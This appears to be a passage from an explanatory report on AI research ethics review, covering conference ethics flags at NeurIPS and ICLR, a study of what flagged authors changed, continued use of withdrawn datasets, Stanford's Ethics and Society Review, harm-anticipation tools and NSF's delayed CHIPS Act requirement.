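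The trend then reversed. NeurIPS (2024) lists 958 flagged papers for that year, 5.5% of submissions, and flagged papers at ICLR rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. Flag rates depend on what reviewers notice, what the form asks and which subjects are popular, as well as on what authors do, so neither a fall nor a rise shows much about authors. The organisers' reasoning would imply that researchers had suddenly become more careless. A much better measure would be the share of papers with a confirmed issue in a random sample that ethics reviewers judge by the same standard each year.

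### Ethics reviewers at NeurIPS in 2026

When recruiting ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) explained that they comment on a paper's risks and suggest ways to reduce them, while the main programme committee alone decides whether to accept it. In rare cases, the programme chairs may reject a paper that grossly violates the Code of Ethics. The conference has invited authors in that position to revise and resubmit, with guidance on how to do so.

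The ethics flag has a narrower purpose than it had in 2021. In its 2026 handbook, NeurIPS tells technical reviewers to request an ethics review only for a major concern that needs an expert and would justify rejection if correct. Reviewers who request one should not lower their score in anticipation. If the problem is already clear, they should instead report it to the area chair, who decides whether to ask for a revision or reject the paper. The handbook's examples of clear problems include a paper that fails to discuss how its method could be used for harm.

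These instructions should produce fewer false alarms, and they make ethics part of ordinary reviewing, which NAACL's ethics chairs had hoped would eventually happen. They also rely more on the judgement of technical reviewers and area chairs. A reviewer has to recognise a potential harm, estimate how serious it is and decide whether to call for an expert, and the 2021 experiment suggests that two committees would often disagree on these judgements. Reviewers who are unsure may well choose the first option on the form, which covers both no concerns and very minor ones.

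The conferences also differ widely in how many ethics reviewers they have. NeurIPS had 641 for 21,575 submissions in 2025, while ICML had 56 for 24,661 submissions in 2026 (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*). If technical reviewers at ICML flagged 3% of papers, each ethics reviewer would have about 13 to read, even if each paper got only one ethics review. NeurIPS asks its ethics reviewers to take no more than five.

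Outsiders will find it hard to check how well the new arrangement works. NeurIPS lets authors decide whether the ethics reviews of their accepted papers become public, and those who received harsh reviews have a reason to keep them private. The organisers could still publish yearly counts of flags, confirmed issues and disagreements without identifying any paper, as they did for 2021.

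## Do authors change their research after an ethics flag?

Authors mostly don't change their research after an ethics flag, according to what appears to be the only study that has followed flagged papers after a conference rejected them. In September 2026, Nishi and colleagues compared 446 papers flagged at ICLR with later public versions. The authors had changed the research in a way that addressed the concern in only 17% of cases, and the study had no comparison group, so even those changes can't be attributed to the flags. Many researchers have also kept using datasets that the creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons, sometimes noting the withdrawal in the same paper.

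### Following papers after rejection

Nishi and colleagues chose ICLR because it publishes every submission with its reviews, while NeurIPS and ICML publish rejected papers only if the authors agree. They collected submissions from 2021 to 2026, along with 185,194 reviews, and searched the reviews for a ticked ethics flag. They then took the flagged papers that ICLR had rejected or the authors had withdrawn and looked for later versions of them.

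| Step | Papers |
|---|---|
| Submissions to ICLR | 47,893 |
| Flagged by a reviewer | 2,498 |
| Of these, rejected or withdrawn | 1,857 |
| Likely later version found | 601 |
| Later version confirmed | 446 |

The team searched OpenAlex, an open index of academic work, using title variants, authors' surnames and terms from the abstract. Searching by title alone would have missed many papers, because authors often change the title, abstract or list of coauthors before resubmitting. The team ranked the results by similarity, then read each likely pair to check that both papers came from the same project.

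ICLR's public records of ethics flags begin in 2022. The number of flagged papers rose from 107 that year to 1,100 in 2026, mostly because the conference grew. It had 3,422 submissions in 2022, according to Paper Copilot's *Venue Summary*, and 19,525 in 2026, according to ICLR (2026). The share of submissions flagged rose from about 3.1% to 5.6%. Some of that rise may have little to do with harm to society, because in 2026 ICLR treated undisclosed use of language models as a violation of its code of ethics, and reviewers who suspected it may have flagged the paper.

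### Changed wording and changed research

For each of the 446 pairs, the researchers found the concern in the original review, compared the relevant parts of the two versions, and chose one of five labels. "Procedures" meant consent, release, access, oversight or governance. "Methods" meant data, models, evaluations or experimental design.

| Label | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No observable change related to the concern | 217 | 48.7% |
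| Mainly rhetorical: claims, limitations or discussion of harms | 153 | 34.3% |
| Procedures and methods | 57 | 12.8% |
| Primarily procedures | 14 | 3.1% |
| Primarily methods | 5 | 1.1% |

The "mainly rhetorical" papers in effect changed their framing, while the last three rows show changes to the research itself. For the model that works out where a photograph was taken, adding a paragraph about stalking would be rhetorical, restricting access would change procedures, and making the answers less precise would change methods.

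In the 76 papers whose research changed, some teams removed identifiers from their data or changed who could access it. Others introduced consent or IRB review, added safety evaluations, checked for leakage, or changed how people annotated the data.

Four researchers did the labelling and met regularly to keep their standards consistent, but they don't report how often they agreed. Changes to the research can be hard to separate from changes to the publication. Nishi and colleagues give safer release plans as an example of a valuable change to a publication, but they label a change in release as a research change.

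### Promises made during rebuttal

To find out why authors changed so little, Nishi and colleagues read the complete reviews and rebuttals for 25 papers, which they picked to cover a range of situations. The research appeared to have changed in 11 cases, the authors had already been following the practice in question in 6, and there was no apparent change in 8. Nine cases concerned fairness, and the rest concerned harmful applications, research practice, or privacy and security.

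Authors often replied at length to the ethical criticism and conceded part of it, then left the concession out of the next version. Several treated the concern as a disagreement about the conventions of their discipline rather than a reason to change their work. The researchers attribute the dropped concessions to authors' incentives. During the discussion, authors gain by agreeing with reviewers, who can still raise their scores. After a rejection, those reviewers have no further say, and the next conference's reviewers may never notice the problem.

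This explanation fits the incentives well, but the study doesn't report how often authors dropped a concession. Authors may also have made a promise in good faith during a rebuttal period of a few days, then found that keeping it would take months.

In at least one case, the reviewer who stressed ethics gave the paper its highest score, a 6, while the others gave it a 4 or 5. An author in that position can easily conclude that the technical complaints led to the rejection, and fix those first.

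The team invited researchers from all 25 papers to an interview, and three accepted. The first interviewee described the resubmission as "mostly similar", with an extra table and more metrics, and thought reviews existed "mostly to filter out papers". The third rewrote the introduction and abstract but left the methods and results essentially unchanged, and compared review to a coin flip.

The second interviewee accepted several of the reviewers' concerns as "fair points" but considered the main criticism a matter of presentation. The team cut all the disputed material, rewrote the introduction for computer scientists and recruited 5,000 people for another round of annotation. The new annotation was a lot of work, but the interviewee didn't describe it as a response to an ethical concern. Cutting the disputed material made the paper easier to publish but didn't necessarily settle whether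 the criticism was right.

Nishi and colleagues acknowledge that three people out of 25 can't represent flagged authors. Those with the strongest feelings about their reviews may have been the most likely to reply.

### Reasons the figure could be too low

The study could have missed authors who responded most strongly to a flag. It found no confirmed later version of 1,411 of the rejected or withdrawn papers. Most of those authors may have given up after a rejection, or may still have been revising, since papers from 2026 had only a few months to reappear. But some could have abandoned a project because of the flag, and others could have redesigned one so thoroughly that a search based on its old title and abstract would not find it. If the flag had either effect on one in twenty of the missing projects, that would add about 70 cases to the 76 and nearly double the number of projects affected.

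The sample also leaves out the 641 flagged papers that were neither rejected nor withdrawn. A conference has the most power over these papers because it can make acceptance conditional on changes, as ICLR did for five papers in 2023.

Many flags didn't require a change in the research. Some at ICLR, for instance, concern plagiarism. At NeurIPS in 2021, ethics reviewers found no issue in about a third of flagged papers. If the same were true of these 446, about 290 would have had a real problem, and the 76 changes would be 26% of that number.

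Not all of these authors had received an ethics review. In 2023 ICLR gave priority for ethics review to flagged papers with an average score above 4.5, so many researchers whose papers were rejected probably saw only a ticked box and a comment from one technical reviewer. The study is therefore better evidence about flags than about advice from specialists.

Some security researchers whom Hantke and colleagues interviewed defended rejecting papers over ethics partly because it teaches people, and one called it "a learning experience". Nishi and colleagues' results don't refute this, because ICLR rejects most papers on technical merit, so few authors would have had reason to connect the rejection with the flag.

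### Reasons it could be too high

Some of the 76 teams would have made the same changes without a flag. Sixty-two of the 76 changed their methods, for example by adding an evaluation or a check for leakage, which technical reviewers often request. A team may also have added a safety test because rival papers had begun to include one, or described its consent process because the next conference's checklist included it. When a second version mentions an IRB for the first time, the team may have had approval all along. In six of the 25 review histories, the team was reporting an existing practice.

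The researchers didn't trace unflagged papers in the same way, so they can't say how often such changes occur without a flag. If 12% of comparable unflagged papers had changed similarly, flags would account for 5 of the 17 percentage points.

In the study, most flagged papers that were rejected and later reappeared in recognisable form kept the questioned methods and procedures. A conference can't assume that authors will address a concern just because a reviewer has raised it.

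### An experiment that could settle it

Conferences can randomise parts of peer review. ICML did so in 2026 to study the use of language models by reviewers, as Kim and colleagues describe. An experiment on ethics flags could work like this:

1. Technical reviewers flag papers as usual, but the authors don't see the flags yet.
2. The ethics chairs discard mistaken flags and deal immediately with any paper that could do serious harm.
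3. For each remaining paper, an ethics reviewer records which change to the research would address the concern.
4. Chance decides which authors receive the flag and the ethics review, and which receive only the ordinary reviews.
5. Two years later, people who don't know which group a paper was in compare its versions. The organisers ask the authors what became of projects that never reappeared.

If authors would make the relevant change to 10% of papers without a flag and 17% with one, the experiment would need about 370 papers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. ICLR's 1,100 flags in 2026 might be enough even after screening, but not if the organisers could trace only a quarter of the papers, so the organisers would have to ask authors directly.

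The obvious objection is that the conference would be hiding a known concern from half the authors. In a milder version, the conference would show all the authors the flag and give a random half a full ethics review as well. This would measure what the specialists' review adds, but not the effect of the flag itself.

An easier approach would be to compare what later happened to flagged papers just above and just below ICLR's 2023 cut-off of 4.5, since these papers were probably of similar quality. But only 190 papers had flags that year, and few would have been close to the cut-off.

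### Disclosure, earlier review and better matching

Nishi and colleagues mainly propose that authors confidentially tell the next conference about an earlier flag, giving its category and saying whether they changed the research or disputed the concern. An independent ethics reviewer could then assess the matter, while the new technical reviewers would learn nothing about the previous reviews, scores or venue.

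This directly addresses the loss of leverage and leaves the new conference free to disagree with the old one. But a flag usually comes from a single reviewer and is often mistaken, so authors would have to keep responding to reviewers' errors. It would be fairer to carry forward only concerns that an ethics reviewer had confirmed. The requirement would also be hard to enforce. ICLR's flags are public, but NeurIPS doesn't publicly label the papers it sends for ethics review, so another conference would have to trust authors to report them or arrange to share records. Authors could also choose a conference that doesn't ask about earlier flags. Hantke and colleagues' interviewees raised the same problem about rejections on ethical grounds, though a junior researcher hoped that smaller conferences would eventually copy the leading ones.

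Nishi and colleagues also want conferences to require a short ethics submission before the full paper, while the team can still change its data and experiments. The timing is right, but at a conference the size of ICLR this could mean nearly 20,000 extra documents a year, most of them about projects with few ethical issues to discuss. Limiting the requirement to new datasets and studies of people would be more practical.

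Their last suggestion is to match reviewers to papers more closely, since authors ignore critics who seem to have misunderstood the work. According to Bengio and colleagues, NeurIPS in 2021 had 92 ethics reviewers with expertise in bias and fairness for 34 papers flagged in that area, but only 13 with expertise in legal compliance for 28 papers. A year later, Luccioni and colleagues reported that the categories on the form still made matching difficult. Better matching should make criticism more credible, but reviewers would still have no leverage over authors whose papers were rejected. Reviewers from an author's own subfield may also share its habits, including its choice of datasets.

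### Datasets that their creators withdrew

Whether to use a withdrawn dataset is a research choice that outsiders can observe, because papers normally name their data. It is an easier test than anticipating harm, since somebody else has already found the problem. Luccioni, Corry and colleagues (2022), in *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets*, describe what happened to three well-known collections:

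- **Duke MTMC** consisted of video of people on Duke University's campus. An internal investigation found that its creators had violated the IRB's requirements. They deleted it in 2019, and the lead author apologised in the student newspaper.
- **MS-Celeb-1M** was Microsoft's collection of faces from the web, gathered without consent. Many of the "celebrities" were private individuals. Microsoft removed it in 2019, telling the *Financial Times* that "the research challenge is over".
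- **Tiny Images** contained slurs and offensive pictures. Its creators withdrew it in 2020 and asked people to stop using it and delete their copies.

Only in the third case did the creators publicly tell researchers what to do.

In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) measured how often researchers used Duke MTMC and MS-Celeb-1M after both datasets were withdrawn in 2019. They read a 20% sample of the papers citing these datasets or others derived from them, and checked which papers had used the data. In papers published in 2020, they found 73 uses of the Duke data and 54 of the Microsoft data. Multiplying by five gives roughly 365 and 270 uses that year. These are low estimates, because nobody has a complete list of the derived datasets. Some of the experiments may have predated the withdrawals, but it is very unlikely that all of them did.

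Most of the use was indirect. *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, an earlier count by Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, identified at least 135 papers that had used Duke data since its removal, at least 116 of them through derived datasets. The most popular derived dataset, DukeMTMC-ReID, was still free to download. It is a test set for person re-identification, which means recognising the same person in footage from different cameras. A student who downloaded it might never have visited the original page or heard that anything was wrong.

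News of the withdrawal may also have spread unevenly. In *One Venue, Two Conferences*, Zhao, Gu and colleagues (2022) found that Chinese and American researchers at NeurIPS seldom cite each other. They suggest that this separation kept arguments about such datasets from reaching researchers in China, some of whom, they say, went on using the Duke data. The separation is well documented, but the evidence for continued use is weak, because two of the three papers they cite for it date from 2017 and 2018, before the withdrawal.

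Ignorance can't explain every case, because some authors mention the problem themselves. A July 2025 paper, *Occlusion-Guided Feature Purification Learning via Reinforced Knowledge Distillation for Occluded Person Re-Identification*, tests its method on six datasets, three of them derived from Duke's, and notes that the creators abandoned these "due to privacy concerns". In October 2026, *How Private is Private?* compared methods for hiding people's identity in pictures of faces. One of its sources is MS1MV2, which derives from MS-Celeb-1M. The paper still uses the data, although it acknowledges that nobody in the pictures consented and its broader impact statement names a specific misuse of the work. This discussion of risk is better than most of what NeurIPS authors wrote in 2020.

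Researchers probably keep using withdrawn datasets in large part because they are convenient and make results comparable. *A review of Recent Techniques for Person Re-Identification* (2025) presents results on Duke MTMC because it is one of the two datasets used most in the work the review covers, which allows "a fair comparison", and then mentions that the university retracted it. Reviewers may complain about a missing standard benchmark but seldom object to its use. In face recognition, *MSConv* (2025) trained its models on MS1MV3, which is also derived from Microsoft's collection and which the paper describes as widely used in recent years.

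Ethical concerns have clearly affected some researchers' choice of datasets. *Dynamic Template Initialization for Part-Aware Person Re-ID* (2022) left out the Duke data because of privacy concerns, along with a second dataset that had disappeared from its website for unknown reasons. *Instruct-ReID* (2023) reports checking that none of its re-identification datasets had been withdrawn.

There is no good count of how common each response is now. Peng and colleagues had found 21 GitHub repositories offering models trained on MS-Celeb-1M. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found only four projects using the dataset in December 2022, but it relied on a simple web search for the dataset's name, so the drop may not be real. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) calls continued use after withdrawal "not uncommon" but gives no figure. Repeating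 the 2021 count on recent papers would show whether continued use is becoming less common.

Counting the uses of withdrawn datasets would require some judgement about which uses matter. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled pictures, derives from Tiny Images and is still used, but it has its own ten labels for animals and vehicles, so it doesn't include the slurs in Tiny Images' labels. Researchers may also have good reason to examine a withdrawn dataset to understand systems that companies trained on it.

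In 2022, NeurIPS added a list of withdrawn datasets to its ethics guidelines for authors and reviewers to check. The list would work better if it also named datasets derived from the withdrawn ones, because neither an author nor a search program would match "MS1MV3" to an entry for MS-Celeb-1M. Peng and colleagues recommend that conferences make authors justify their choice of datasets and check whether any have been withdrawn. A conference could also require papers that depend on a withdrawn dataset to report a result on a different one before acceptance, while the conference still has some leverage.

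## Does reflection before the work begins change the project?

Researchers who have tried reflecting before the work begins say it changes some projects. In a survey about the first year of Stanford's Ethics and Society Review, 58% of respondents said the process had influenced the design of their research. But only four of 16 interviewees could name a specific change, and nobody appears to have published a check of whether teams kept their commitments. In 2022 Congress told the US National Science Foundation to ask applicants for similar reflection, but the agency doesn't appear to have done so yet.

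Early review ought to have an advantage over the ethics flag, because a plan is easier to change than a finished paper.

### How the ESR works

The ESR began in 2020 with grants from the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Its founders attached it to funding because AI researchers at Stanford usually need money, even when they don't need approval from an IRB. Bernstein and colleagues describe these steps:

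1. Applicants submit a statement of a page or more with their proposal. They describe risks to society as a whole, to groups within it and to other parts of the world. They then set out principles for reducing those risks and explain how their own design follows them.
2. HAI reviews the proposals on merit as usual, and passes on only those it wants to fund.
3. At least two members of a faculty panel read each proposal, one from the applicants' broad field and one from a different field. They write comments and rate their concern from 1 to 5. Applicants see the comments but not the rating.
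4. The panel meets to discuss the proposals that worry it most, and decides which applicants must respond.
5. Those applicants reply in writing, or talk to one of the panel's chairs, and commit to ways of reducing the risks.
6. The panel sends its recommendation to HAI, which makes the final decision and releases the money.

The panel's exchange with applicants takes one to two weeks, according to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*. The disciplines on the first panel included anthropology, history, medicine, philosophy and computer science.

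The organisers added the part about principles and design after seeing early statements, in which applicants often named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely. Applicants also confused the ESR with the IRB. In Stanford University's *Q&A*, David Magnus, one of the founders, recalls a team developing wearable robotic devices that had thought carefully about its volunteers' safety but had not considered users' privacy outside the laboratory.

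### What applicants missed

In its first year the ESR handled 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for smaller "seed" grants. The panel asked for a response on all six large proposals and on ten of the seed proposals (29%), three of them more than once. It eventually supported all 41.

Comparing the researchers' statements with the panel's comments gives the best evidence on whether these researchers could anticipate harm. On 26 of the 35 seed projects, panellists raised an ethical issue that the applicants had not mentioned. The table shows the most common concerns.

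| Concern | Statements that raised it | Projects where the panel added it |
|---|---|---|
| Who is represented in the data or among users | 18 | 6 |
| Matters for the IRB, such as consent | 14 | 6 |
| Involving affected people in the design | 13 | 8 |
| Dual use | 10 | 8 |
| Harm to society as a whole | 10 | 5 |
| Harm to particular groups | 7 | 11 |

If the dual-use figures don't overlap, somebody saw a dual-use risk in 18 projects, and the applicants had missed it in eight of them. They missed it even though their funding depended on a compulsory statement about harm, and the instructions asked them to imagine an outside company copying their work.

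But two extra readers will nearly always think of something to add, and not all of it matters. The panel let 18 of the 26 projects go ahead without a response, so it can't have considered most of the new issues very serious.

Panellists were better at finding problems than at solving them. They suggested a way to reduce a risk for only six projects and a possible collaborator for two. Several applicants wanted more help. A medical researcher said the hard part was judging how important a concern was and whether the benefits outweighed it, and that the ESR had not helped with either.

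### The people behind the 58%

Bernstein and colleagues sent their survey to the lead researchers on the 35 seed projects, and researchers from 23 projects answered. The published version, Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Society Review*, gives the 58% a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77%. An interval that wide implies a very small sample. With a margin of about 20 percentage points on each side, the usual approximation gives:

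n ≈ 1.96² × 0.58 × 0.42 / 0.20² ≈ 23

The finding that the ESR influenced most projects probably rests on 15 of 26 answers. Another result also fits 26 respondents, since the 73% who agreed that the ESR had made public criticism of their project less likely would be 19 people. For 15 out of 26, the exact method for small samples gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77%. If one researcher from each of the 12 projects that did not respond had replied and said no, the share reporting an influence would have fallen to 39%.

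All the respondents were willing to go through the ESR again, but 37% of those whose proposals had passed without a response would do it only if a funder required it. Everyone whose proposal had been sent back for a response said they would do it voluntarily, which is encouraging because they had experienced more of the process.

The interviews give a better idea of what "influenced" meant. Sixteen researchers from 15 projects took part between December 2020 and February 2021:

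- Four could name a concrete change. One had changed how the team worked with local experts, and another its approach to privacy and dual use. The other two described larger changes.
- Six said it was too early to point to a change but expected the ESR to shape their work.
- Five saw no effect on the design.
- One thought the ESR could have had an effect, but the panel's concerns were about data the team had already collected.

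In the most striking case, Bernstein and colleagues report that a project on buildings and well-being changed its guiding research question. The researcher was a little more tentative, saying the team "might flip our whole research approach to being about privacy". If it did, that was a basic change to the research, which a reviewer of the finished paper could hardly have brought about. Even reflection at the grant application stage can come too late, as it did for the researcher whose data already existed.

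Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge the study's limits. They did not know what the researchers thought or did about ethics beforehand, and a few researchers had applied partly because the programme included the ESR. The study also had no comparison group, and grant proposals often change before the first experiment even without such a review. In the *Q&A*, Bernstein said that the process had benefited "the design of half of projects", but a survey of researchers' impressions cannot support a claim that strong.

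### Promises to the panel

A research team that wanted to build AI tutors received one of the large grants. The panel asked whether schools would use the tutors to replace teachers. It also worried that a system rewarded for keeping students enrolled would focus on those easiest to keep, at the expense of poorer students, who drop out more often. The team promised to design the system for use with a teacher in the room, test it with diverse groups and consult experts on educational equity. If the team kept these promises, the promises affected both the model and its evaluation.

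Another team was developing sensors to detect stress at work. It recognised that an oppressive employer or government could use them for surveillance, but its statement offered no specific safeguard. After meeting with a chair, the team explained how it would protect its data and promised to describe the design's privacy features in every paper. The panel accepted this. The promise applied to the team's papers and did not address how an employer might use a commercial version.

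Stanford is unusually well placed to find out whether researchers act on such promises, because it has the original proposals and the written commitments. Bernstein and colleagues planned to ask for updates in researchers' annual grant reports. Comparing the commitments with those reports, and with the eventual papers and code, would take little effort. Even without a comparison group, Stanford could then count the promises kept rather than rely on researchers' impressions.

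### The toxicity project

By November 2024 the ESR had reviewed more than 160 proposals from over 250 researchers, worth more than $67 million, according to Stanford HAI (2024). Bias came up in 80% of HAI's projects, deliberate misuse in 61% and worsening inequality in 60%. These figures include risks that panellists raised, so they don't show how many the applicants identified themselves. Still, misuse came up much more often than in the NeurIPS impact statements of 2021.

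The most detailed example from these later years is an algorithm that predicts whether new chemicals are toxic. It can help a company avoid making a dangerous product, but someone could also use its predictions to find a poison. The researchers noticed this while working through the example risks in the ESR's template. They promised to publicise the tool's intended uses and monitor how people used it.

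The panel thought these measures were too weak for something so attractive to malicious users and encouraged the team to go further. The researchers then consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, and concluded that existing guidance was inadequate. They voluntarily went back to the ESR for more help, and it began developing a framework for dealing with misuse of AI in biomedicine.

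The researchers did much more than most authors do after an ethics flag. They identified a specific harm, planned some control over use and kept looking for better safeguards when nobody required them to. The example also suggests that prompts can help, since the template started the process. But the account comes from the people who run the ESR and ends with the framework, so we can't tell from it whether the team changed the algorithm, restricted access to it or set up the monitoring.

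There appears to be no evaluation of the ESR after its first year. No other university appears to have adopted it, although Stanford offers the materials for download and the ESR's founders hoped to work with other universities and companies.

### Conversations about advanced AI

A conversation can also make researchers think about risk, even when no grant is at stake. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, 92 of them chosen from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML the year before. Gates asked when they expected advanced AI and what they thought of two arguments for worrying about it. The researchers were divided on both the argument based on the alignment problem and the one based on such systems' incentive to avoid being switched off.

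Five or six months later, Gates contacted the interviewees again, and 95% replied. About half (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. That is a large response to one conversation, whereas the short texts in Field's small experiment hardly changed opinions. Unlike a text, an interviewer can answer a researcher's particular objection.

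But a new action at work could be as minor as reading an article, so the share who changed their research was probably well below 15%. The interviews also dealt with advanced AI in general more than with each person's own projects. There was no comparison group, and people may have been polite to an interviewer they had met. (ChatGPT can't explain the results, at least, since it came out after the follow-up.)

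Interest in changing research topics was limited. Of the 55 people who answered a question about working on alignment, 13 were potentially interested, and Gates tended not to ask sceptics. Almost all of the 13 said they would first need to learn more, or need a more specific research question or some incentive. Those who weren't interested often felt the problem was not theirs to address. Many of the researchers assumed governments, leading companies or society would deal with it.

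### Software that suggests harms

Several groups have built software to help researchers examine their own projects when they have no panel or interviewer.

BLIP, a tool by Pang, Santy and colleagues (2024), collects online articles about technologies that had undesirable effects, then summarises the effects and sorts them by area of life. Fifteen computer science researchers tried it in two studies. With BLIP, they listed more consequences, and more varied ones, than they did from memory or with an ordinary web search. Some of these were relevant to their current projects.

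AHA!, by Buçinca, Pham and colleagues (2023), starts from a description of an AI system and the people it affects. It combines each group of people with a way the system could go wrong, and online workers and a language model describe the harm that would follow. For five imagined systems, it produced 4,113 descriptions of harms. The workers and the model together gave a more diverse set than either did alone. Nine professionals in responsible AI found the method useful, but some worried that people would check a list of harms instead of thinking about them.

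Farsight (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) is a tool for people who build applications by writing instructions for a language model. As they write, it shows them news about related AI failures and suggests possible uses, affected people and harms. In a test with 42 people, those who had used Farsight were afterwards better at identifying harms on their own. This result is more useful than a longer list of harms, because it suggests that people learned something they could apply without the tool.

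All three studies measured the harms people listed or what they thought of the tool. None followed a project to see whether it changed. After identifying their concerns, the ESR's applicants still wanted to know which mattered most. Do and colleagues' interviewees had not used the tools that already existed, so even a good tool may have little effect unless a funder or supervisor asks researchers to use it.

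### The law that NSF has yet to carry out

NSF, which funds much of the basic research at American universities, already asks applicants about "broader impacts", meaning benefits to society. Section 10343 of the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law on semiconductors and research, requires it to ask about harms too. The law, as codified in *Title 42* of the U.S. Code, gave NSF 24 months from 9 August 2022 to make applicants include ethical and societal considerations in their proposals where these apply. NSF must evaluate these considerations before making an award and factor them into its decision to the extent its director thinks necessary.

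An applicant may describe any "readily foreseeable or quantifiable risks to society", including products that could do significant harm, along with ways to reduce the risks and collaborations that could help. Or the applicant may state that no such risks are apparent. NeurIPS offered theorists a similar sentence in 2020, and applicants could use this one just as freely. But the law also tells NSF to develop guidance on what counts as readily foreseeable, which NSF could use to limit such statements.

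The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the CHIPS and Science Act Section 10343* (2024) appeared on 27 August 2024, 18 days after the deadline for the new instructions. NSF gave people until 15 November to comment. According to Social Science Space's *NSF Seeks Input on Research Ethics* (2024), NSF said only that the responses "may be used" to inform future policies and programmes.

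In their response, the Stanford team proposed that NSF ask about harms in the existing section on broader impacts, and recruit one or two extra reviewers with suitable expertise when a proposal needed them. This would probably take less time than setting up a separate panel. But applicants might get less help improving their proposals than they do from the ESR, because reviewers who score a proposal have less reason to offer it.

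More than two years after the deadline, NSF does not appear to have introduced the requirement. In December 2025 it was still amending its 2024 guide for applicants (National Science Foundation, *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide*, 2025). In February 2026 the National Science Board, which sets NSF's policies, found that the two existing criteria for judging proposals, intellectual merit and broader impacts, were appropriate (*Merit Review Changing Landscape*, 2026).

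NSF published a draft replacement for the whole guide in June 2026. The University of Michigan's *NSF Releases Request for Information* (2026) lists some of the changes, and a statement on ethical or societal risks is not among them. The list does include new rules on "dangerous gain of function" research, but these focus on infectious agents and toxins, so they cover far less than section 10343. Comments closed in August, and NSF's *Revisions to the NSF Guidance on Financial Assistance* (2026) says there will be another 30-day comment period. NSF hopes to issue the final version in the first half or middle of the fiscal year that began in October 2026, so it could still add the requirement.

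Congress also told NSF to fund research on the ethical implications of the work it supports. NSF's research ethics programme, which has run for some years, helped pay for the ESR and announced 19 awards in autumn 2024 (the National Science Foundation's *Ethical and Responsible Research (ER2) 2024 Awards*). One NSF grant will fund a study of what happens when ethicists and social scientists work alongside scientists in genomics, neuroscience and AI. Little data exists so far on how such partnerships affect the scientists, according to UC Santa Cruz's *NSF grant explores impact of embedding ethics into genomics, neuroscience, and AI*.

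### What early review costs

The ESR took applicants little time. One engineer said they and their colleagues spent two hours thinking up "bad ways of using this technology", because they didn't want the panel to catch them missing something obvious. Most NeurIPS authors in the 2020 survey spent a similar amount of time or less on their impact statements. The engineer's team, however, did this thinking before starting the work and knew that somebody would read the result. No interviewee wanted a shorter statement, but nearly all said they wouldn't have had time for a much more demanding process.

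Reviewers' workload is a bigger obstacle. Magnus called scale the ESR's biggest challenge, since reviewing 35 or 40 proposals is very different from reviewing 400 or 4,000. If two panellists read each proposal, 4,000 proposals would require 8,000 readings, before any exchange with applicants. Bernstein and colleagues estimate that staff or postdoctoral researchers could screen out about half of the proposals first.

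A large funder can attach ethics review to grants, as the European Union did with Horizon 2020, its research programme from 2014 to 2020. The programme required an ethics self-assessment from every applicant and reviewed every proposal it was considering for funding. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* describes how European Research Council staff first checked proposals that raised no immediate issue. Two or more outside experts screened the rest, and only serious or complex cases went on to a fuller assessment. NSF could use a similar filter, though someone would have to check that it didn't exclude projects from further review because their applicants had failed to notice a risk.

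A panel that influences funding can also make researchers uneasy. Eleven of the ESR interviewees agreed, to varying degrees, that the panel should be able to reject an especially problematic proposal, but five of them wanted applicants to have every chance to revise first. Engineers were more hesitant. Some feared that the panel would start scoring proposals on their social value, or block research into difficult subjects because of harms that might never happen. At least one panellist had wanted to veto several projects. Bernstein and colleagues reply that researchers can still seek funding elsewhere. That is a good answer while only one Stanford programme uses the ESR, but it would no longer be if NSF adopted it.

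### Uses that nobody can foresee yet

The usual objection to early review is that nobody can know what basic research will lead to. David Guston, who directed a centre on nanotechnology and society at Arizona State University, partly agrees. In *NSF CHIPS and Science Act Request for Information Response* (2025), he argues that methods based on quantifiable risk can't manage a new technology because there are no data yet on its effects on society. He would rather treat anticipation as a systematic inquiry into several plausible futures than as a prediction.

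*Making the Most of the “Ethical and Societal Considerations”*, his 2023 essay in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how researchers at his centre tried this by adapting life cycle assessment, which measures a product's environmental burden from manufacture to disposal, for solar cells that were still in the laboratory. Designers could then choose a less polluting version before anyone built a factory. The approach depends on knowing roughly what the technology is for. That is clear for a solar cell, but a researcher developing a new optimisation method may have no idea who will use it.

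The ESR's first year suggests that, at least for applied projects, someone can foresee many of the harms that researchers miss. Panellists added issues to 26 of the 35 seed proposals. They knew no more about the future than the applicants did, but they came from other fields and looked at the projects differently. Likewise, anyone who considers what a toxicity predictor does can see how a poisoner might use it. Neither case shows whether a panel could foresee harms from theoretical work, such as a theorem.

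For basic research, "none that we can foresee" may be the best honest answer to a question about risks at the application stage. That answer becomes less adequate as the work takes shape and the team starts to think about data, users and release. Section 10343 directs NSF to encourage researchers to update their account of risks in the annual reports they already write. If a theorist found in the second year that her method was good at identifying faces, the annual report would give her an occasion to disclose this while she could still decide what to publish.
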